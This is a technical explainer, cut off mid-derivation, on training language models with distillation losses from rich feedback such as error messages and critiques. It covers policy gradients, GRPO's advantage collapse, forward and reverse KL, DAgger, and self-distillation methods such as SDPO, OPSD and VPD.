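# Distillation losses as substitutes for an unknown reward in reinforcement learning from rich feedback

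## Background: rewards, rich feedback and distillation

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually a single number, even when the checker produces more information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives an example from programming. A model writes a program that crashes on a test, so the attempt scores 0. The crash also produces an error message that identifies a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. With this message, a programmer could go straight to line 73 instead of rereading the whole program.

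This second kind of information is called *rich feedback*, and it includes error messages, failed tests, written critiques and correct solutions. The standard training algorithms need a number, which an error message does not provide. A family of methods from 2026 instead trains the model to match the probabilities of a copy of itself that has more information, so these methods do not maximise the reward directly.

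### Expected reward and the policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Call the prompt $x$ and the response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$. Before token $t$, the *state* $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over next tokens in each state and therefore over whole responses. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ scores the response: in the coding example, 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The *expected reward* is the average

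$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

over the training prompts and over the responses that the policy itself produces. With a 0-or-1 reward, $J$ is just the success rate.

It may look as though gradient methods can't raise $J$, because a test suite has no derivative. But the parameters don't affect the reward of a given response. They affect only how probable that response is, and probabilities do have derivatives. This gives the *policy gradient*:

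$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In practice, the training program samples a response, subtracts a baseline $b$ from its reward, and raises the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the difference, or lowers it if the difference is negative. Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, and a good choice of baseline makes the estimate less noisy. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) sets out the general approach, and Williams's REINFORCE method is an early case of it. The formula requires $r$ for every attempt, but not an explanation of why an attempt failed.

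The difference $r - b$ is a rough estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

### GRPO and its blind spot

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has become a widely used way to do this for language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper version of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the baseline. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward instead:

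$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the same weight $A_i$. Suppose two of eight programs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division by the standard deviation each passing program gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. In the program that crashed, the 72 lines before the crash get the same −0.25 as the line that divides by zero. Sound lines also appear in programs that pass, so these errors average out, but only over many samples. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a finer version, in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the step scores from that token on. That reward model also has to be trained.

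A worse problem arises on hard tasks, where all eight programs may fail. Every reward then equals the average, so all eight advantages are zero and the rewards from that prompt contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight pass. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names this effect advantage collapse and warns that loss curves can look stable while it happens.

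If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as Koyluoglu (2026) points out in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*. For eight attempts, that is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Koyluoglu also ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, eight times on each of 37,970 maths problems before any further training. The model was right every time or never on 51.4% of them.

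Better scheduling can remove some of this waste. Koyluoglu's remedy predicts which prompts will give mixed results before the model generates anything, and it increased the accuracy gain from training on maths by about 32%. But no schedule helps with a problem that the model never solves. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, collected 738 maths problems that a small model had failed in all 512 attempts, and training on them with GRPO left benchmark scores unchanged. In the coding example, eight failures would have come with eight error messages, which GRPO has no way to use.

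### Distillation and the two directions of KL

*Distillation* provides a much denser signal. Usually, a small *student* model learns to reproduce what a larger *teacher* model does (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023, *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*). At each position, the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a 1,000-token response comes with 1,000 distributions to match instead of one score. Learning from rich feedback uses the same method with a different teacher, usually the student itself with the error message in its prompt, as in SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues).

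Training the student to match requires a measure of mismatch. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, because the average runs over the distribution written first. *Forward KL* puts the teacher first, KL(teacher ‖ student), and *reverse KL* puts the student first, KL(student ‖ teacher). A close relative is the *forward cross-entropy*, $-\sum_a p_T(a)\log p_S(a)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It exceeds forward KL by exactly the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely the teacher spreads its probability. With the teacher held fixed, changing the student's prediction at a given prefix (the prompt plus the response so far) can't alter that entropy, so the two losses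 have the same gradient there.

A two-token example shows the effect of the direction. Suppose the program has reached line 73 and the next token can only be "if", which begins a check for a zero denominator, or "return", which begins the division without that check. The logarithms are natural.

| | Teacher (if / return) | Student (if / return) | Forward cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
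| Teacher nearly certain | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Student nearly certain | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

When the teacher is nearly certain, reverse KL is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$. The whole penalty comes from "return", which the student writes half the time and the teacher gives a probability of only 0.01. Forward KL gives this mismatch little weight because it averages over the teacher's choices, and the teacher almost never picks "return". If the roles are swapped, so that the teacher writes "return" half the time and the student almost never does, forward KL gives the large penalty instead.

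Reverse KL heavily penalizes a student for doing things the teacher wouldn't, while forward KL heavily penalizes it for leaving out things the teacher would do. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) explain in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* how this affects a student too small to copy everything: forward KL pushes it to cover the teacher's full range, but reverse KL lets it concentrate on the part it can reproduce. Either divergence is infinite if the distribution written first gives a token any probability and the other gives it none, as Di, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their definition in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*.

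Distillation also requires choosing whose text to compare the two models on. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that this choice is independent of the direction of KL, although in practice forward KL tends to be used with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. Training is *off-policy* if the prefixes come from responses the teacher wrote, and *on-policy* if they come from responses the student has just produced. On-policy sampling is useful because a model in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's clean prefixes hasn't practised continuing after a mistake, so one early error can lead to several more.

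The evidence favours on-policy sampling, though it can take more computation. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with standard distillation on students from the T5 family of models, and found that the improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues changed only the source of the prefixes and measured a gain of 1.8 points in average accuracy on maths, rising to 3.55 points when training used sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. However, on-policy training has to keep generating new text, whereas stored teacher responses can be reused. In a test with short sequences, Zhao and colleagues reached the same accuracy with much less computation by using the teacher's text. Rich feedback makes on-policy sampling easier to choose, because an error message is about a program that the student wrote.

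### Surrogate losses and DAgger

None of these mismatch measures includes the reward. A distillation loss is a *surrogate loss*, a quantity that training lowers in place of the real goal because that goal is hard to optimise or impossible to compute. Surrogates are common in machine learning and often harmless. For example, image classifiers are trained on cross-entropy although their users care about the error rate. Agarwal and colleagues allowed that distillation might be only a proxy for the main objective and suggested adding a reward term to the loss, which requires access to the reward. In the setting of Agrawal and colleagues, an underlying reward exists but the learner may not know it, in which case it can train only on the surrogate.

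The same situation came up earlier in imitation learning, where a robot or a game-playing program learns from an expert's behaviour. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that makes $T$ decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1 that the learner may never see. It sees only what the expert does, so it minimises its disagreement with the expert instead. The obvious method is to record the expert and train the learner to copy the recordings. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert meets, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one error can lead to situations that the recordings don't cover, where the learner may keep making errors.

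Their algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on states that the learner itself reaches. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. The learner then retrains on the examples from all rounds so far. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

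After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies it has produced has a total cost no higher than the expert's plus $u \times T \times \varepsilon$, up to a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average disagreement with the expert that any policy available to the learner could reach on the states collected in training. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner handles the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest, moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the learner handles every step, and the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For 1,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000, copying recordings can add 100 to the total cost, while the corresponding term in DAgger's bound is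 0.5 if $u = 5$.

The strength of the bound depends mostly on $u$, which is set by the expert and the task. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If a single mistake can't be recovered from, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for copying recordings. The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so a learner that accurately copies a poor expert will perform poorly.

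Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a car learning to drive along the edge of a cliff to show what goes wrong when $u$ is large. If the car drives straight off, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on the expert goes straight too. The car's total disagreement with the expert is therefore low, even though the outcome is terrible. Ross and Bagnell fix this by weighting each action by the cost that the expert would incur after it, but that requires the cost information that the learner lacks.

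The cliff example has a counterpart in language models. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a student trained on-policy with a forward-KL loss to answer science questions. Between training steps 10 and 20, the loss became small while the cross-entropy and the teacher's entropy both approached 12 nats, the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 163,000 tokens. The student was generating text on which the teacher's predictions were close to uniform, and the loss was small because the student matched those predictions well.

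Liu and colleagues describe another problem, with how training measures disagreement. They construct a two-step task with a good policy and a bad one. The good policy does badly in one state, which it rarely reaches but the bad policy reaches often. The good policy therefore has the higher loss on text that the bad policy generated, so a learner that starts with the bad policy keeps it. DAgger's bound still holds, but its $\varepsilon$ is large because it depends on the states that the learner happened to visit.

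For a language model with rich feedback, the expert is the same model with an error message in its prompt, and there is no guarantee that it is a good expert or that it can recover from the student's mistakes. DAgger's guarantee also covers only the learner's final performance, once its disagreement with the expert is low. It does not establish that each update that lowers this disagreement, as measured by the surrogate loss, also raises the expected reward $J$. This matters because real training runs stop well short of a perfect match.

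## From feedback to a teacher and a loss

For many tasks, such as writing a summary or a cover letter, nobody can write a program that computes the reward. A person who reads the result usually replies with a comment. In an example from Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, a reader finds a summary mostly accurate but notes that it overlooks the main character's motivation. The comment identifies the missing part but contains no number that a policy gradient could use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that chatbot users routinely write such critiques. These critiques are usually missing when the model is in use, because users want a good answer on the first try, so training has to improve the answers that the model gives without feedback.

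In programming, the reward exists, because unit tests produce a score along with the error message. A method can train on the message and leave the score out of its loss, while the researchers still record it. Most published experiments work this way. Hübotter and colleagues trained models on programming problems with unit tests and science questions with known answers, and left tasks without a checker to future work. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used maths problems with answer keys.

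When a task has a recorded score, researchers can check whether the success rate rises as the surrogate loss falls. For conversations with users, they would have to collect ratings first. The evidence is therefore strongest for accurate and specific feedback, such as error messages and worked solutions, and weaker for users' comments, which can be vague or wrong.

### One step of SDPO

The method of Hübotter and colleagues, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization or SDPO, repeats five operations:

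1. Sample a prompt and let the student write a group of attempts at it.
2. Run each attempt and collect its feedback $f$.
3. Build a second prompt that contains the original question and the feedback.
4. Compute the probabilities that the same model gives to the tokens of the original attempt when it reads the second prompt.
5. Update the parameters so that the student's probabilities move towards these.

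The second prompt begins with the question. If an attempt in the group solved the problem, its text comes next, labelled as a correct solution. If none did, the error message comes next, introduced as feedback on an earlier unsuccessful attempt. The prompt ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly. The training program then places the student's attempt where the model's answer would go. Hübotter and colleagues compared prompts and found that a solution and the error message together trained a better student (48.3% accuracy) than the solution alone (42.6%) or the error message alone (39.9%).

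The pass/fail result doesn't appear in the loss, but it affects training by determining which attempts the prompt can present as correct. If the reward were truly unobserved, the program couldn't fill in that part of the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, tested SDPO without it by cutting the group to one attempt per prompt, so that no other attempt could supply a solution. Accuracy on a financial tagging task dropped substantially. They attribute this to the raw failure message, which often shows that something went wrong but not which decision caused it.

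In step 4 the teacher writes nothing. The model reads the second prompt and the finished attempt in one pass, and at each position it produces a distribution over the next token. Because the text already exists, the model can process all positions at once, which is much faster than generating a new response. At position $t$, the student's distribution is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$ and the teacher's is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, f)$, with the same parameters $\theta$ in both. The loss for one attempt is

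$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, f)\big]\Big).$$

The operator sg, for stop-gradient, makes the update treat the teacher's probabilities as constants. The two distributions share parameters, so without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the mismatch by making the model ignore the feedback.

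### The log-ratio as an advantage

The gradient of this loss looks very similar to the policy gradient. Take one position and write $\pi(a)$ and $q(a)$ for the student's and the teacher's probability of token $a$. Differentiating the reverse KL gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} + \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a).$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, a step that lowers the loss follows the direction

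$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\big], \qquad A(a) = \log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The log-ratio $A(a)$ takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient. It is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more probable and negative for those it makes less probable. A programmer can therefore turn an existing GRPO implementation into SDPO mostly by replacing the advantages. The new advantages give a separate weight to every possible token at every position, including tokens that the student didn't write.

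The name "advantage" can mislead because the log-ratio contains no reward. It estimates the real advantage only to the extent that the feedback shifts probability towards tokens that lead to higher reward. Hübotter and colleagues describe these advantages as biased with respect to $J$, whereas GRPO computes its advantages from observed rewards.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the user replies "Don't include n." In Python, a range stops just before its second number, so `range(1, n)` would have been right. The table lists the tokens of `range(1, n + 1)` with invented probabilities, for a simplified case where only two tokens are possible at each position.

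| Token written | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | Alternative token | Its log-ratio | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range(` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | `[` | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| `1,` | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 | `0,` | −0.41 | 0.002 |
| `n` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | `10` | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 | `)` | +2.08 | 1.146 |
| `1` | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.09 | `0` | +1.61 | 0.051 |
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | `,` | 0.00 | 0.000 |

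The total loss is about 1.20, and 1.15 of it comes from the plus sign. At that position, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.20/0.90) \approx -1.50$ for the plus and $\ln(0.80/0.10) \approx +2.08$ for the closing bracket. The update makes the plus less likely and the bracket more likely, although the student never wrote a bracket there. A gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the two scores that the model converts into probabilities would lower the plus's probability from 0.90 to about 0.83.

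At the next token, the teacher's probabilities are close to the student's again. The teacher is continuing the student's text, which already contains the plus, and "1" is the obvious continuation. A "0" would also repair the program, so the teacher in this invented example gives it slightly more probability than the student does. GRPO would have given all six tokens the same negative weight, or zero weight if every other attempt in the group had also failed.

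Hübotter and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real probabilities of Qwen3-8B. Most log-ratios were close to zero, and the tokens that gained probability were those that would change the range to exclude n. The model located the mistake from a three-word comment, without seeing a correct solution.

### Approximations and a slowly changing teacher

The full loss compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position, and storing both takes a lot of memory. SDPO keeps only the $K$ tokens that the student considers most likely, typically 100, and merges all others into a single "tail":

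$$\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top-}K}\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} \;+\; \pi_{\text{tail}}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tail}}}{q_{\text{tail}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{tail}}$ and $q_{\text{tail}}$ are the probabilities that remain outside the top $K$. A response of 1,000 tokens still receives 101,000 separate weights. The approximation loses information when the correction starts with a token to which the student assigns very low probability. That token is in the tail, so the update can raise its probability only together with those of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

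Two more changes make training stable. One replaces reverse KL with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$, where $m = \tfrac12(\pi + q)$ is the average of the student distribution $\pi$ and the teacher distribution $q$. This divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, so a single token on which the two distributions differ greatly can't produce a very large loss.

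The other change slows the teacher down. If the teacher always uses the student's latest parameters, each update also moves the target of the next one, and errors can build on themselves. SDPO can instead give the teacher its own parameters $\theta'$, which follow the student's as a moving average:

$$\theta' \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta' + \alpha\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the teacher takes about 69 updates to cover half the distance to a student that has moved and then stopped. Another option is to mix the log-probabilities of the current teacher with those of the initial one. In the coding experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, training with a teacher that was not slowed eventually diverged, and its best accuracy was 36.1%. The moving average reached 49.3%, the mixture 50.6%, and a teacher frozen at its initial parameters 48.8%.

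### The formal problem and the assumption on the teacher

Agrawal and colleagues state the general problem behind methods like SDPO. A prompt $x$ comes from a distribution $\rho$, a reward may follow each token, and $J$ is the expected sum of these rewards. With unit tests, every reward is zero except the last. In each round of training, the feedback turns the current model into a teacher $\pi_T$, which stays fixed while the student minimises

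$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

$D$ can be any measure of mismatch, such as the reverse KL used in SDPO. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, uses forward cross-entropy and adds credit for later tokens.

The reward doesn't appear in this loss. The connection between the two is an assumption about the *teacher gap* $\Delta$, the difference between the teacher's and the student's expected reward:

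$$\Delta := \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

In words, the model should do at least as well on average with the feedback in its prompt as without it. This is plausible for a model that has read the error log or a correct solution. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that self-distillation makes no sense otherwise, because there would be no reason to expect a student to improve by copying a worse teacher.

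The assumption is fairly weak because it concerns an average over prompts, so the teacher can be worse on some of them. Suppose the teacher solves two equally common prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the student solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Then $\Delta$ is 0.10, but a student that copied the teacher perfectly would get worse at the second prompt. A learner that never observes the reward can't measure $\Delta$, so it has to rely on the general argument that feedback helps.

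$\Delta$ measures complete responses that the teacher would write from scratch, but SDPO trains on the teacher's next-token probabilities for text that the student wrote. A model that can write a good solution after reading the answer key may still be poor at continuing a bad one.

The opposite can also happen. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on single, very difficult programming questions. When the initial teacher wrote answers with feedback in its prompt, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on almost all of these questions and never solved 78% of them. The gap $\Delta$ was therefore close to zero at the start. Repeated training on the teacher's token probabilities still led to solutions, so a teacher can give useful local corrections before it can solve the problem.

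### Other teachers and other targets

In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), the method of Zhao, Xie and colleagues, the teacher reads a reference solution from the dataset. For example, the student might see only a request for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$, while the teacher also sees a worked solution that ends in 14 and an instruction to solve the problem with its own approach. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) prints a longer version of the instruction that forbids copying or paraphrasing the reference and encourages backtracking. According to *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the student first writes a response, and the training program then replays it under both prompts. The teacher doesn't generate anything. The instruction makes a fresh attempt at the problem a natural continuation of the teacher's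 prompt.

Unlike an error message, a reference solution doesn't depend on what the student wrote, so the OPSD teacher has to find the student's mistake by itself. But the method needs only one attempt per problem and doesn't check whether the student's answer was right. It requires a dataset with solutions and a model that can follow them. Zhao, Xie and colleagues warn that if a problem is too hard for the model to understand, the teacher can't give useful guidance even when given the solution.

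OPSD keeps its teacher frozen at the initial parameters, which stabilises training and helps keep the student close to its starting point. Its loss can use any divergence. Agrawal and colleagues describe OPSD as a Jensen–Shannon method, but the version published at ICML uses forward KL.

The OPSD experiments also show that a student's mismatch with its teacher can have little to do with correctness. Zhao, Xie and colleagues measured forward KL separately for mathematical tokens and for style words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". For the smallest model, in the training configuration, it averaged 0.85 on style words and 0.14 on mathematical tokens. Without a correction, the student would mostly have learned the teacher's style. OPSD therefore caps how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss at one position.

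Zhang and colleagues change the feedback before giving it to the teacher. After each failed attempt, their method, RESD, has the model write a short diagnosis that links the failure to a particular step. It also maintains a "playbook" of general lessons across problems. The model labels existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral for the current attempt, and the program deletes those with at least as many harmful labels as helpful ones. The teacher's prompt then contains the diagnosis, the playbook, the original message and, if there is one, a past solution. With a single attempt per prompt, the diagnoses and the playbook more than made up for the missing solutions on the financial tagging task. This suggests that the error messages already contained the useful information, but that the teacher used it poorly in raw form.

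In the method of Song and colleagues, called RLTF-SD, the teacher does write. The model produces a first answer, receives a critique and writes a revised answer $y'$. The update then raises or lowers the probability of $y'$ given only the original prompt, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(R(x,y') - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big],$$

where $R(x,y')$ is the reward of the revised answer and $b$ is the average reward of the *first* answers. The choice of baseline is important. Suppose that two of eight first answers pass and all eight revisions pass. If the baseline were the average of the revisions, every weight would be $1 - 1 = 0$, and training would stop exactly when the critiques work best. With the first answers as the baseline, every revision gets a weight of 0.75.

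This method needs an observed reward and uses text from a different distribution than the student's own. An exact correction would multiply each term by the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ to the probability of $y'$ under the prompt with the critique, and the average would then equal the true gradient of $J$. But this ratio is a product over all tokens. If each token contributes a factor of 1.05, a 200-token answer has a ratio of about 17,000, and a few such answers can dominate the update. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the correction and accepting the bias.

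SDPO, OPSD and RESD all depend on the model's existing ability to interpret feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that this puts a ceiling on learning. As the student absorbs the easy corrections, adding the feedback to the prompt changes its predictions less and less, and the training signal fades. Their method, VPD, therefore trains the teacher as well. It alternates between SDPO's loss for the student and a second loss for the teacher, which is based on the score

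$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x,f)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t,f)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The second expression is the sum of the log-ratios that SDPO uses as advantages. VPD trains the teacher so that this sum is high for attempts that succeeded and low for attempts that failed. In the Python example, the sum for the six tokens is about −1.6, which is the right sign for a wrong program.

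VPD trains such a score by classifying each attempt separately as a success or a failure, relative to a moving threshold. The usual method, which compares a good and a bad response to the same prompt, doesn't work here because the teacher's prompt includes a critique specific to each attempt, so no two attempts share a prompt. The reward is used to train the teacher, while the student's loss remains a pure distillation loss. The teacher and student share one set of parameters, so training the teacher also changes the student.

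### Inferring the reward instead

Another way to use feedback is to estimate the reward from it and then maximise the estimate, which ordinary policy-gradient training can do. Hübotter and colleagues list several such methods. Some use a separate, frozen model to convert a comment into rewards for individual tokens, and others ask a strong language model to write a reward function. An estimated reward can also score new attempts that nobody has commented on, which a comment in a prompt can't do directly.

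However, the conversion can lose information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *MulFeRL* that turning verbal feedback into scalar rewards compresses its detailed diagnosis into a coarse label. Maximising an estimated reward is also risky, because the policy will tend to find responses that the estimate overrates. Distillation towards a fixed teacher has a natural stopping point, since the loss is zero once the student matches the teacher, but the student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

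MulFeRL itself avoids both. When all attempts at a problem fail, it adds a critique to the model's context and samples again. It updates the policy only after a checker confirms that some of the new attempts succeed. The feedback helps the model find better responses, while the observed reward determines what it learns from them, so the method doesn't work without a checker.

Xu and colleagues prove that a learner can maximise a reward that it never observes, under explicit conditions on the feedback. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a text response. It considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which is a description of the task that is detailed enough to determine the reward of every action. The proof needs three assumptions:

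- The true description is among the hypotheses, and the learner can work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies.
- The learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

In their example, a learner guesses the outcome of a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it guesses heads and the response is "match", it can rule out a probability of 0. A richer response, such as the remark that the coin seems to favour tails, could let it rule out more. The algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any single remaining hypothesis.

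The total reward that HELiX loses compared with always acting optimally grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The size of the bound also depends on how informative the feedback is. Xu and colleagues calculate this for a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options per step. The table's last column gives the size for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

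| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty of learning | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The complete solution | constant | 1 |

The first row is the pass/fail reward, and the other rows show how much a learner loses by reducing richer feedback to that single bit.

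These guarantees don't carry over to SDPO or OPSD. HELiX never changes the model's weights. In practice, it prompts a language model for several hypotheses and the best action for each, then asks it to score every hypothesis-action pair. Xu and colleagues found that this version earned more reward on Battleship and Minesweeper than a model that reasoned its way to one action at a time. They also prove that learning is impossible if the feedback has no connection to the reward. Self-distillation needs such a connection too, but the assumption $\Delta \ge 0$ covers only the result, a better teacher, and doesn't specify which properties of the feedback would produce one.

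Sometimes a learner doesn't need the reward function. Xu and colleagues describe a task in which the feedback directly reveals the best action but contains no information about the rewards. HELiX solves this task in one step because it stops exploring once its hypotheses agree on the best action. Self-distillation can also benefit from this kind of feedback. A teacher given the feedback "use `range(1, n)`" can pass the correction on to the student without estimating its reward.

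## When matching the teacher equals maximising reward

Copying one particular teacher is equivalent to maximising reward. If the reward is known, this teacher has an exact formula, which gives a standard for judging real teachers, such as a model with an error message in its prompt.

### The optimal teacher

Take a single prompt and suppose that a checker can score every response $y$ with a reward $r(y)$. Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the best responses, even ones that the current policy $\pi$ almost never writes. Many training methods therefore charge a price for moving away from $\pi$:

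$$\max_{\pi'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the price. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

We can check this by solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi'$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi' = \pi^*$.

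*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu et al., 2026) calls $\pi^*$ the *optimal teacher*. It reweights the student's own responses and adds no new ones. If the reward is 0 or 1, the probability of each correct response relative to each wrong one increases by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the student is right 20% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.72, and the optimal teacher is right with probability $0.2 \times 2.72 / (0.2 \times 2.72 + 0.8)$, or about 40%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.39, and the teacher is right about 65% of the time. The teacher gap $\Delta$ is therefore 0.20 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 at $\beta = 0.5$.

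Such a teacher would be most valuable on hard prompts. If the student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a GRPO group of eight almost never contains a success, but the optimal teacher at $\beta = 0.1$ would succeed on 96% of its attempts. The teacher cannot succeed on prompts where the student's chance of success is exactly zero.

### Why the gradients agree

Now train the student to match $\pi^*$ with reverse KL, holding the teacher fixed. By the definition of $\pi^*$, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$ equals $\log Z - r/\beta$, so

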